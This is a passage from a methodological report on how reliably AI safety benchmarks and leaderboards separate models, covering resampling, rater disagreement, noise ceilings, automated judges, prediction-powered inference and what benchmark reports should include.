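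*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranks six chatbots by how often they give harmful replies, according to a model judge instead of human raters. It repeats the ranking with 12 wordings of the judge's instructions and resamples the test requests 1,000 times. The safest and least safe chatbots rarely changed places with others (reversal rates of 1% or less). The other reversals were among the four in the middle. Each chatbot answered each request only once, so the test doesn't measure how much a chatbot's answers to the same request vary.

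The largest reanalysis of leaderboards covers coding, customer service and general chat, but not safety. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) resampled the items of 14 benchmarks and re-ranked all the models each time. They grouped models whose ranges of likely ranks overlapped. In 12 of the 14 benchmarks, several models shared the top group. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the top group contained 13 of 173 models.

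They also estimated that luck inflates the winning scores by 0.09 to 3.86 points across the benchmarks, and by more than one point in seven of them. To check these estimates, they picked winners on half of each benchmark's items and scored them on the other half. Correcting for luck reduced the average error in the winning score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

The method draws fewer items than the benchmark contains, because an ordinary bootstrap is unreliable when models are tied. For SWE-bench Verified, each resample had 268 tasks. The two tied leaders each came first in about 30% of resamples, and the third-placed model in 26%. If the models do differ slightly, these figures overstate the uncertainty in their order, since scores on 268 tasks vary about 1.4 times as much as scores on 500.

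### Dropping votes from preference leaderboards

Resampling shows how results vary by chance. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) instead looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. They studied leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which measure people's preferences rather than safety, so a refusal can be the safer answer and still lose the vote.

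These leaderboards use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength θ. The probability that model i beats model j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

Huang and colleagues fitted this model to all the votes and used an approximation to estimate how much each vote contributed to the gap between two leaders. They then removed the most influential votes and refitted the model to confirm that the order had changed. The approximation might miss a smaller set of votes whose removal would also change the order, so the true minimum could be lower.

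In an older release of Chatbot Arena data, removing two of 57,477 votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview into first place ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. In both votes, the new leader had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Such votes have a large effect because they are very unlikely under the fitted model. Removing three votes was enough to change which models were in the top five.

However, the share of votes removed can be misleading. Suppose two models are compared n times and one wins k more votes. Removing k of the winner's votes produces a tie, but the lead has a standard error of about √n votes, so it is significant if k is at least 1.96√n. With 57,477 votes, that is 470 votes, or 0.8% of the total. A large arena can therefore fail Huang and colleagues' 1% robustness threshold even if its leader is significantly ahead.

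The last column below applies this calculation to each arena as if all its votes were between the top two models.

| Arena, with human votes | Total votes | Votes removed to change the leader | Lead needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 470 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 339 |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 201 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 307 |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 | 114 |

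Real arenas spread their votes over many models, so the true thresholds are lower. The comparison still suggests that the leads in the first three arenas were far too small to be significant and that the lead on MT-bench was borderline. Huang and colleagues attribute MT-bench's robustness to its expert raters and 80 carefully chosen questions. The larger gap between its top models probably also contributed, since Huang and colleagues also found that close scores are easier to reverse.

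The same check is easy to do for the reward models above. Removing two of the 450 items, both of which only the leader got right, would put the second-placed model first.

### Two earlier warnings

Similar concerns predate guard models. In *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels*, Foley (2018) studied 343 web pages that people had rated for controversy. The best published classifier had an AUC of 0.856, up from 0.743 in the original study. To estimate what AUC a person would get, Foley simulated human raters in six ways, 10,000 times each. The most optimistic simulation scored a randomly drawn rating against the average rating. Its median AUC was 0.890, and the middle 90% of results ran from 0.862 to 0.917. The most pessimistic simulation had a median of 0.639.

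Foley concluded that the dataset was exhausted, meaning that nobody should believe a further improvement without more labels. The warning about small improvements was sound, since with so few pages, random choices among the existing labels could move the AUC by several points. But the ceiling was doubtful, because a human's score is not an upper limit for a model, and the best classifier still scored slightly below the optimistic range.

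In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) asked what share of people would agree with a classifier's decisions. Their method first separates a person's stable opinion from occasional slips. In the Jigsaw toxicity dataset of 1.8 million comments, raters sometimes saw the same comment twice. On comments where between 55% and 60% of raters agreed, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time. If a person departs from their usual answer with probability f, two of their answers differ with probability 2f(1 − f), which gives f = 0.177.

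If six of ten raters call a comment toxic, the share whose usual answer is "toxic", after allowing for slips in both directions, is (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 2 × 0.176), or 65%. The same correction recovers a model's true accuracy from noisy labels. The method then draws a new set of labels from these estimated opinions and scores the classifier against each label instead of one majority label.

For toxicity, one classifier's AUC fell from 0.973 to 0.726. A hypothetical classifier that always gave the majority label, and so scored perfectly against the majority labels, had an AUC of only 0.734. For recognising objects in photographs, the same kind of classifier kept an accuracy of 91.1%, because people rarely disagree about what the objects are.

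The imaginary classifier's accuracy is the highest that any classifier could achieve, but its other scores are not, although Gordon and colleagues describe them all that way. The real classifier flagged 49.9% of the comments that individuals considered toxic, slightly more than the imaginary one's 49.4%. A classifier with graded scores could also get a higher AUC by ranking a comment that 45% of people find toxic above one that nobody does. The correction for slips was also only partial. On 577 comments that some people had rated at least three times, it moved the estimated accuracy 27% of the way towards the value based on those people's most common answers.

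The deconvolution changes what a score means, but it doesn't test whether a gap is due to chance. Since then, datasets such as DICES have included every individual rating, and the LeWiDi competition has scored systems on how well they predict disagreement among raters. But in comparisons of guard models, *HaloGuard 2.0* and its competitors still report F1 against one label per reply.

### Can rankings be stable when scores are noisy?

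The order of models on a leaderboard is often stable even when their scores are not, because hard items and strict raters tend to lower all the scores together. Defenders of leaderboards can argue that the order is what users care about.

*RealGuard* (2026) and *HaloGuard 2.0* report different scores for five of the same guard models on the *WildGuard* test set. The differences range from 0.2 to 1.2 points, as large as some of the gaps between the leading models. But all five scores differ in the same direction, and the models rank in the same order in both papers.

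Studies usually measure the stability of a ranking with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Hisada and colleagues scored 18 models on their Japanese version of HealthBench and on a plain machine translation. The two rankings were similar despite a large change in individual verdicts, with a τ of 0.817 and 14 of the 153 pairs of models in opposite orders. Verdicts changed on 17.7% of the criteria whose text differed between the two versions, compared with 7.3% when the grading was simply repeated.

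Rankings with a high τ can still order closely scored models differently, though. With 18 models, τ would still be 0.88 if the first and second swapped places, the third and fourth did the same, and so on down the list. Most pairs in a long ranking are far apart and easy to order. In the study of judge instructions, the average τ was 0.89, yet the four chatbots in the middle still changed places.

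The resampling method also affects how stable a ranking appears. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), a benchmark of 899 knowledge questions, repeatedly scored models on random subsets. With 90% of the questions, the leader never changed and the top ten had an average τ of 0.97. With 50%, the leader kept first place 94% of the time and τ was 0.89. If the subsets contain no repeated questions, the 50% test has about the same sampling error as drawing 899 new questions. The 90% test has only a third of that error, so it makes the ranking look too stable. Even on this fairly stable leaderboard, gaps below about two points were not significant.

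Rankings can also stay mostly intact when some labels are wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) corrected labels in image recognition benchmarks and found that rankings changed less than accuracy did. This is reassuring about the broad order of many models, but it doesn't help someone choose between two guard models half a point apart.

### Which gaps are real?

The table sorts some of the gaps above by what the published data can support.

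| Comparison | Gap | Status |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard over the small classifier in *HoloAegis*, XSTest | 0.36 in AUC | Clearly real |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview over GPT 5.1, *OSGuard* | 16.6 points | Clearly real |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard over HaloGuard 2.0, *WildGuard* test set | 8.8 points | Clearly real |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard over Shieldstral, *WildGuard* test set | 0.3 points | Unresolved |
| HaloGuard 2.0 over Qwen3Guard, six-set average | 0.06 points | Unresolved |
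| First over third reward model, *RewardBench 2* safety | 0.4 points | Unresolved |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard over PolyGuard-Qwen, *WildGuard* test set | 2.8 points | Undecidable from labels and scores alone |

The last gap would not be significant if the two models differed on 105 replies, as assumed earlier, but it would be significant if they differed on only 40, because the threshold would fall to 2.2 points. *HaloGuard 2.0* took its competitors' scores from other reports, and you can't tell from F1 scores alone how often two models differ.

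Testing whether a gap would hold with a different panel of raters requires the individual ratings as well as every model's answers. If the raters in the *WildGuard* test set marked replies unsafe at about the same rate as in the final labels, a kappa of 0.50 means that pairs of raters agreed on about 86% of replies. Roughly a fifth of the labels, or 350, would then be two-to-one decisions, more than three times the number of replies on which two leading models probably differ. A different panel might have reached the opposite verdict on many of the replies that separate the models.

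The ceiling is just as uncertain. If all replies are equally contested, a perfect classifier would have an F1 of about 95 on this test set. If all the disagreement is on evenly split replies, its F1 would be about 71, which the leading models have already passed. The majority labels can't show how much of the gap between 81 and 95 a better model could close.

Developers sometimes review the labels themselves to see whether a model's apparent errors are labeling mistakes. For *HaloGuard 2.0*, they examined 3,107 errors by an intermediate version of the model and attributed 19.4% to wrong labels in the benchmarks. For the earlier *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which screens users' prompts, they judged 731 of 1,420 apparent failures to be wrong labels. Both reviews used the developers' own policy as the standard, so a label could count as wrong because the original raters defined harm differently.

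Reviewing only a model's failures also favours that model, because it leaves in place the successes that rest on wrong labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* found that the best model's accuracy on a set of difficult images rose by 8.0 points when either the original or the corrected label was accepted, but by 1.0 point when only the corrected label was accepted for images that had one.

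## Can an automated judge stand in for some of the raters?

An automated judge can replace some but not all human ratings, and at most about half of them when the evaluated model is at least as good as the judge. The judge is a language model that labels each item using the same instructions as the raters. Detecting model A's 2-point lead takes 16,780 conversations with one rating each, and a judge can label that many cheaply. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that most evaluation pipelines either treat the judge's output as the truth or apply only rough corrections.

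Builders still have to show that the judge labels items as people would. They do this by measuring its agreement with human ratings, so the validation has its own noise ceiling and limited power. Suppose a judge gives the population's majority label 90% of the time, and a builder checks it on 100 conversations with one rating each. The expected agreement is 74%, with a standard error of 4.4 points. Converting agreement to accuracy against the majority label raises the standard error to 7.3 points. The 95% interval then extends about 14 points on either side of 90%, which is too wide to distinguish an excellent judge from one that is worse than a typical rater.

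### Bias that more items can't remove

A judge that labels every conversation acts as a single rater, so its biases never average out, and they can reverse a ranking. Suppose the judge is right on 75% of conversations, and models A and B are both right wherever the judge is. On a two-label task, each model agrees with the judge on that 75% and on every conversation the model gets wrong, because the judge is also wrong there and only one wrong label exists. Model A, with a true accuracy of 82%, matches the judge on 75% + 18% = 93% of conversations. Model B, at 80%, matches it on 75% + 20% = 95%. The less accurate model scores 2 points higher, and having the judge label more conversations doesn't correct this.

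*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that this reversal happens for any group of two-label classifiers that are right on every item the judge gets right. Real models only approximate that pattern, but their ranking can still change substantially, as it did for ten leading models when the answer key came from Llama-3 70B, which gets 79% of MMLU questions right.

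A judge that usually agrees with human raters can still rank two models in the wrong order. If its verdicts match the human ones 90% of the time for each model, its errors can raise or lower a model's score by up to 10 points. They might raise the weaker model's score and lower the stronger one's, so without further assumptions, only a true gap of more than 20 points guarantees the right order. To guarantee it for a 2-point gap, agreement would have to exceed 99% for each model.

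Automated judges also distort the rates that safety reports quote. If 5% of a chatbot's replies are unsafe and the judge is right on 90% of both safe and unsafe replies, it flags 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 95% = 14% of replies as unsafe. In simulations from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), confidence intervals around such uncorrected rates missed the true value far too often, except when the true rate was near 50% and false alarms and misses cancelled out.

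Correcting a judge for a known bias can make its choices worse, and a builder needs human ratings to know whether it will. Judges often prefer longer answers, for example, so a builder might adjust their scores for length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that this adjustment made the choice of the best summaries worse on SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human scores. People had also given the longer summaries higher scores, with a correlation of 0.79. The adjustment helped on another dataset, where length was unrelated to quality.

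### Combining many judge ratings with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference uses a small human-rated sample to measure the judge's bias, whatever its cause, and then removes it. The judge rates a large random set of N items. People rate a separate random sample of n items from the same source, and the judge rates those too. The estimate is

average judge score on the N items + average of (human score − judge score) on the n items

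Suppose the judge flags 14% of 10,000 replies as unsafe. On another 200 replies, the judge flags 15% and people flag 6%. The estimated unsafe rate is 14% + (6% − 15%) = 5%.

The estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the judge is, because the judge's expected score is added once and subtracted once, leaving the expected human score. This requires the human-rated items to be a random sample and the judge's model and instructions to stay the same throughout. If the builder sends people only the replies that are hard for the judge, the correction no longer applies to the rest.

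A bad judge can still make the estimate noisy. Its variance is

variance = Var(judge score)/N + Var(human score − judge score)/n

With many judge ratings, the first term is almost zero. The second is small only if the judge's scores rise and fall with the human scores. If the judge and human scores have equal variances and a correlation below 0.5, the resulting estimate is less precise than the average of the n human scores alone.

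A tuned version avoids this by giving the judge less weight when the correlation is weak. With the best weight, which the builder estimates from the data, n human-rated items are as informative as

n / (1 − r² / (1 + n/N))

items without a judge, where r is the correlation between human and judge scores. With unlimited judge ratings this simplifies to n / (1 − r²). At a correlation of 0.7, 200 human-rated items are then worth 200 / 0.51, or about 390.

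| Correlation between judge and human scores | Worth of 200 human-rated items, with 2,000 further judge ratings | With unlimited judge ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 218 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 259 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 361 | 392 |
| 0.9 | 759 | 1,053 |

For right-or-wrong scores, Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased estimator is more precise on the same data. An older method, the Rogan–Gladen correction, estimates how often the judge is right on safe and on unsafe items, then uses those estimates to correct the observed rate. It does badly with weak judges. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, its intervals were about ten times as wide as those of a tuned prediction-powered estimator when the judge was 60% accurate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that bias-corrected judge scores are more precise than human ratings alone only for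 some combinations of judge accuracy and true score.

To compare two models, the builder applies the same formula to the paired differences between their scores. In the running example, a single rater and a judge with 90% accuracy favour the same model on 74% of the conversations where A and B differ, if their errors are independent. The correlation between the two sets of differences is then about 2 × 0.74 − 1 = 0.48. With unlimited judge labels, the number of human ratings needed falls from 16,780 to about 12,900. Even a perfect judge would reduce it only to about 10,700, because the builder still has to check the judge for bias against noisy human ratings.

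### How many human reviews to plan for

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, adapts this approach for planning studies. The judge rates all N items, and people review a random subset. The analysis predicts the human rating for every item from the judge's rating and uses the reviewed items to correct the predictions. The estimator is doubly robust, meaning it is valid if either the predictions or the assumed probabilities of review are right. The investigator sets those probabilities, so the estimate is valid even if the predictions are poor.

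Planning starts with an ordinary power calculation, which gives n*, the number of human-rated items needed without a judge. Rearranging Kim's variance formula gives the number needed with one:

n = (1 − R²) / (1/n* − R²/N)

R² is the squared correlation between the human ratings and the predictions. If n* is 200 and R² is 0.70, 2,000 judge ratings reduce the number of human reviews needed from 200 to 65. An investigator who can collect 100 human reviews needs no more than 400 judge ratings. However many items the judge rates, the number of human reviews needed can't fall below n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 here.

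An R² of 0.70 corresponds to a correlation of 0.84. Someone who entered a correlation of 0.70 as R² would plan 65 reviews when the study needs 108.

More judge ratings help mainly when the judge predicts human ratings well. For a target of 100, doubling the judge ratings from 200 to 400 lowers the number of human reviews needed from 33 to 25 if R² is 0.8, but only from 95 to 92 if R² is 0.1.

Kim also considers judges that are better on some kinds of item than others. In one example, a judge rates 500 items of a kind where R² is 0.8 and 500 of a kind where it is 0.3. For a target of 200, the design with the fewest human reviews has people review 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second, or 94 in all. Reviewing both kinds at the same rate would take about 102. This reduction is modest, and in Kim's comparisons it ranged from barely 2%, when the two values of R² were 0.6 and 0.3, to 12.9%,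 when they were 0.8 and 0.1. A poor allocation can require many more reviews, since it takes 195 to match the precision of the 94 if 150 are of the first kind and 45 of the second.

R² is the weak point because it has to be estimated from a pilot study. If a 50-item pilot gives an R² of 0.70, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.53 to 0.82. The example above would need about 100 reviews at the low end of that range and about 40 at the high end. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low value. The framework also assumes one human rater per item and treats that person's rating as the gold standard, so it doesn't account for unreliable raters.

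### Why judges save less on the best models

Benchmark builders most want help with new models that may be better than any available judge, but Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge is least useful there. If the judge agrees with human verdicts at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, r² is at most 0.5. The judge multiplies the value of human labels by at most 1 / (1 − r²), so it can at most double that value, which means saving at most half the labels.

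For example, suppose a chatbot gives safe replies 95% of the time and the judge's verdicts are right 95% of the time. If all the judge's mistakes are false alarms, it flags 10% of the replies, and half of those are really unsafe. The squared correlation (r²) between its verdicts and the human labels is then 0.47, and each human label provides as much information as 1.9 labels would without the judge. If all its mistakes are missed unsafe replies, it flags nothing and is useless, although its agreement rate is still 95%.

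This is a serious limitation for safety benchmarks, where scores are often high. If a chatbot is safe 98% of the time, even a judge that agrees with people 97% of the time can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

The proof assumes right-or-wrong scores, randomly chosen items and an estimator that is unbiased for any judge. A similar limit applies to a judge that gives probabilities instead of verdicts when the builder uses prediction-powered inference. A better judge raises the limit, and one that makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model could reduce the number of human ratings needed by up to a factor of four. Larger savings are therefore possible when judging an answer is much easier than producing it, or when a builder has enough data to train a specialised judge.

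In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, adding a judge that scored answers as right or wrong less than doubled the effective sample size, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2 7B. Using Llama-3.1 405B's probabilities instead of its verdicts increased the gain, and the effective sample size slightly more than doubled for a model about 5% less accurate than the judge. Dorner and colleagues also report that the gain rarely exceeded 50% in earlier applications.

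The theorem is about the score of one model. For the gap between A and B, if all errors are independent, a judge with 90% accuracy could multiply the value of human labels by 2.8 when those labels are perfect, but by only 1.3 when they come from single raters at q = 0.8. The theorem also applies to crowd workers who stand in for experts. If their majority is less accurate than the model, their labels can't reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half.

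### The alternative annotator test

Prediction-powered inference requires some human ratings in every evaluation. Some researchers instead want to be able to stop collecting them once the judge has passed a test. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test of whether the judge represents a group of raters as well as one of its members does.

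1. The researcher sets one rater aside. For each item, the researcher finds the share of the remaining raters who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as the absent rater.
2. The judge earns a point if its share is at least as high as the rater's, and the rater earns a point if the reverse is true. A tie gives both a point.
3. Averaging the points over items gives each side an advantage probability. A t-test checks whether the judge's is higher than the rater's minus a margin, ε, which reflects how much cheaper the judge is.
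4. The researcher repeats this for every rater and corrects for multiple comparisons.
5. The judge passes if it wins against at least half the raters.

The test needs at least three raters and, usually, 50 to 100 items. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. On nine of their ten datasets, at least one of six language models passed with some form of prompting.

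The verdict depends heavily on ε. In their analysis of four models, nearly all passed when ε was above 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05. The running example shows why noisy raters make this worse. With three raters and two labels, a rater's expected lead over a judge with true accuracy a is

(2q − 1) × (q − a)

If raters are right 80% of the time (q = 0.8), a judge that tosses a coin trails each rater by 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, so it would pass with an ε of 0.2, given enough items. Calderon and colleagues warn that a judge may pass against weak raters, and recommend a smaller ε when raters agree poorly. But even with an ε of 0.1, a judge with 64% accuracy would pass against these raters, given enough items. With only 100 items and the same ε, however, a judge exactly as accurate as the raters has only about an even chance of passing.

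A judge can also pass the test because most of the labels are the same. On SummEval, people gave 89% of summaries the top score for consistency. Mistral, a small open model, gave top scores about as often and passed the test for consistency, though its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human scores across the whole dataset. In a safety benchmark where most replies are harmless, a judge that almost always answers "safe" could pass in the same way. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives more weight to rare labels.

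The test also favors judges that follow the majority; in Calderon and colleagues' analysis of categorical labels, the ideal judge always gives the majority label. Such a judge would be a poor replacement for raters if the benchmark is meant to measure how raters' opinions are split.

Trying many judges and reporting the best makes it easier to pass. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of automated grading, at least one combination of model and prompt passed for 90 of 103 grading criteria, but only 42% of the 5,787 combinations passed. Some of the best combinations probably passed by luck, so a builder who picks the best of many judges should retest it on new items.

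### Testing a judge when each rater sees few items

The test compares the judge with each rater separately, so every rater has to label dozens of items. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people each rated ten pairs, so the individual comparisons had too little power to be informative. The paper reports the judge's average advantage probability instead.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by pooling the raters. Its bootstrap repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human ratings for each, and replaces one of the three with the judge's label. The judge passes if the test shows, at the 5% level, that the replacement raises disagreement (1 minus Krippendorff's alpha) by less than 10%.

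In simulations with known answers, judges that were better than the raters passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200, while worse ones passed less than 5% of the time. Results were similar on a set of labelled photographs. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

Across 20 datasets and 18 models, 71 of 201 judge-dataset pairings passed with the default prompt. Choosing the best prompt for each pairing after seeing the results raised the count to 95. On DICES-350, a dataset of chatbot safety conversations, alpha among the human raters was 0.20, and replacing one person's label with a model's lowered alpha for ten of the eleven models tested.

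Low human agreement weakens this test too. The test permits a larger loss when people disagree more, so a judge that answers at random can pass when alpha is below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2, a level that DICES-350 barely reaches.

Both tests measure whether a judge can replace one rater. If it replaces one rater in three, the two remaining people can outvote its mistakes. If it replaces all three, its mistakes go into the answer key, and a model that shares them gains an unfair advantage.

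### Agreement among judges

Some builders skip human validation and instead check whether several automated judges agree with one another. The astronomy study mentioned earlier, *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, shows the risk. Two human raters and five language models labelled 90 research questions according to whether later papers had answered them. Two models from different companies had a kappa of 0.60 with each other, but no model's kappa with either human rater was above 0.26.

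Two older models had an even higher kappa with each other, 0.71, partly because both rarely used the label "answered" (two and four times, compared with 25 for a third model). The human ratings were also a weak standard, because the two raters barely agreed and one of them, the study's author, is not an astronomer. The study therefore can't show that the models were wrong, only that their agreement with one another is weak evidence that they agree with people.

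Two judges can agree often at any level of accuracy, though low agreement does prove that at least one of them is making errors. Suppose each judge is right on 70% of conversations. They agree on 40% if they never make the same mistake, 58% if their mistakes are independent, and 100% if they make exactly the same mistakes.

A judge's agreement with itself has the same limitation. In the astronomy study, one judge run twice with identical instructions agreed with itself at a kappa above 0.9. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning lowered kappa to 0.68, and replacing the label names with neutral codes lowered it to 0.57. When given papers that belonged to a different question, the judge still reported that later research had engaged with the question 20% of the time, compared with 74% for the right papers. Tests like these can expose a bad judge without any human labels,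 but passing them doesn't show that a judge is accurate.

Adding judges helps only if their combined score is closer to the human ratings. A builder can treat the average of five judges as a single judge in the prediction-powered formula, and the change in r then measures how much the other four add. If all five make the same mistakes, r stays the same and the builder needs just as many human ratings.

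## What should a benchmark report so that readers can judge a gap?

Most papers that use human raters report how many items and raters they had, but few report how uncertain their results are. Two surveys of papers from language processing conferences measured this. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long AI-written texts. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of rating tasks from 1,603 papers, including 1,901 tasks published between 2022 and 2025.

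| Detail reported | Mei and colleagues, share of papers | Kunilovskaya and colleagues, share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items rated | 85% | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% | 68% |
| Raters per item | – | 63% |
| Items per rater | – | 25% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% (a value) | 42% (a named measure) |
| Standard error, standard deviation or interval | 10% | – |
| Power analysis to set the sample size | 0% | – |

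The true rates may be lower, because Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information at all, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues searched for papers using keywords such as "human evaluation", which favours papers that describe their raters. But some of the tasks with no agreement measure had only one rater per item, so they had no agreement to report.

The number of items each person rated is probably the most serious omission for comparing models. It is missing for three-quarters of tasks, so readers can't tell how much one strict or lenient rater could have affected the result. Only 11 of the 1,901 tasks kept the distribution of raters' labels as the final answer. Neither survey counted how many papers release individual ratings, but *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* notes that public benchmarks often omit the rater identifiers it needed.

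Most of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared results without uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, cautions that this doesn't mean every reported difference is noise. Many of the gaps may be real, but readers can't tell which.

### What to report

**Population, items and raters.** A benchmark should name its rater population and give N, K and R. Otherwise, readers may mistake the views of a few paid workers for those of all users, or assume that thousands of labels came from hundreds of people. Mei and colleagues found a median of three raters among the papers that gave a number. If the gap between models A and B has a standard deviation of 2 points across raters, as in the earlier example, then with three raters its standard error is at least 1.2 points, which is as large as the expected gap.

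**Individual ratings.** Individual ratings let readers check whether a result depends on how the benchmark's builder combined the labels. Card and colleagues recommended in 2020 that researchers share anonymised raw ratings and their analysis code. They also suggested that leaderboard owners publish the predictions of submitted models. Readers need both the ratings and the predictions. Without the models' answers to each item, for example, they could not tell whether the 2.8-point gap on the *WildGuard* test set in "Do small gaps on safety leaderboards survive resampling?" would survive.

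A benchmark should report a **noise ceiling**, with its interval and the method used to estimate it. Without the ceiling, readers may treat either 100% or the agreement between raters as the best possible score. The method matters because the same ratings in the running example give 68% for agreement between two raters and 80% for the ceiling (see "How does disagreement among raters cap the score a model can reach?").

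Agreement figures should also have intervals, because James warns that they look more precise than they are when reported alone. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a study of translated benchmarks, three people sorted 100 Danish items into two categories. All three agreed on 84% of the items (interval 77% to 91%), but Fleiss's kappa was only 0.25 and its interval included zero. These figures imply that one label made up about 92% of the answers, so the items provided little evidence of whether people could recognise the other label. The intervals came from resampling items, so they don't show how much three other people would have agreed.

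A benchmark should report the paired difference between systems' scores, with a confidence interval that accounts for variation in both items and raters. Pairing keeps readers from dismissing a real gap because the systems' separate intervals overlap. Resampling the raters as well as the items, as described in "What changes when the same raters judge many items?", keeps a few unusual raters from making a gap look real when it isn't.

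Benchmark developers should also explain what each error bar measures. Mei and colleagues' appendix lists a standard error of 0.13 percentage points for the 52% of papers that included guidelines for raters. With 284 papers, the standard error should be about 3 points. The listed figure is that standard error divided by the square root of 500, the number of bootstrap resamples, so it measures the precision of the simulation rather than that of the survey. One of their figure captions gives the correct range. With the right standard error, the share of papers reporting any uncertainty is between 6% and 13%.

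A benchmark should report the **minimum detectable gap**, fixed before data collection, which helps prevent readers from taking a non-significant result as proof that two models are equal. "How large must a gap be before a benchmark can detect it?" gives the formula, which needs an estimate of the variance, usually from a pilot study. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a small pilot can understate the variance and make an inadequate design look adequate. If a pilot with five raters finds that the gap varies between raters by 2 points, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 5.7 points, even if the pilot measures each rater's gap perfectly.

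A benchmark should report **scores split by rater agreement**, because an overall score can hide failures on conversations that nearly everyone considers unsafe. As explained earlier, the builder should use one group of raters' labels to sort the conversations and another group's to score the models.

A benchmark should give models the same range of ranks when the data are insufficient to tell them apart, so that readers don't treat their listed order as a finding.

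### A specimen report

The table shows a full report for models A and B beside the leaderboard line it replaces. All the numbers are illustrative. The scores are the expected scores from the running example, where q = 0.8 on every conversation.

| | Bare leaderboard line | Full report |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | A first, B second | A and B share ranks 1–2 |
| Accuracy against single ratings | A 69.2%, B 68.0% | A 69.2% (67.5 to 70.9), B 68.0% (66.3 to 69.7) |
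| Rater population | – | Adult users of the chatbot in the UK |
| Items and raters | – | N = 6,000, K = 1, R = 60, with equal workloads and random assignment; four extra ratings on each of 500 random conversations |
| Data released | – | All 8,000 ratings with random rater identifiers, and both models' answers |
| Noise ceiling | – | 80% (77 to 83), from agreement between pairs of raters, assuming equally contested conversations |
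| Observed gap | – | 1.2 points (−0.3 to 2.7) |
| Gap corrected for label noise | – | 2.0 points (−0.5 to 4.5) |
| Minimum detectable gap, set in advance | – | 3.6 points of true accuracy, with 80% power |
| Observed gap where four other raters were unanimous | – | 1.2 points (−6.4 to 8.8), 206 conversations |
| Observed gap where four other raters were divided | – | 1.2 points (−5.2 to 7.6), 294 conversations |

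The intervals are at the 95% level and assume that raters vary by 5 points in how often they agree with each model and by 2 points in the gap between the models, as in the earlier examples. In the main comparison, each rater judges a separate set of conversations, so the builder can compute the interval for the gap by resampling raters and keeping all of each sampled rater's conversations.

The full report shows that the evidence favors A but is inconclusive, whereas the leaderboard line suggests only that A is better. The report also shows that this benchmark was unlikely to give a conclusive result, because a test with this design would detect a true 2-point lead for A only about 35% of the time. Raising that rate to 80% would take about 26,300 conversations with the same 60 raters, or about 18,800 with 200 raters.

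Even here, pairing narrows the margin of error on the gap. The margin is 1.5 points on either side, but it would be 2.4 if a reader combined the two models' separate intervals as if they were independent.

The last two rows are too imprecise to be useful because most conversations have only one rating, which is otherwise the most efficient way to compare two models. A builder who mainly wants to know how models do on clear cases should collect several ratings for many more conversations. The two gaps are equal because q is the same everywhere in this example. On a real benchmark they could differ, and a lead that came only from conversations that divided the raters would be less reassuring.

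### Guidance and tools

Official guidance handles uncertainty about items better than uncertainty about raters. The main statistical document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of items, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar items that the benchmark could have included. NIST's announcement of the document, *New Report*, says that common methods of analysis can confuse different notions of performance or fail to quantify uncertainty accurately.

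Keller and colleagues recommend mixed-effects models and apply them to 22 language models on three benchmarks. Neither of their definitions of accuracy accounts for how results would change with different raters. The method could account for this if it included a term for each rater, as Homan and colleagues' model of safety judgments did.

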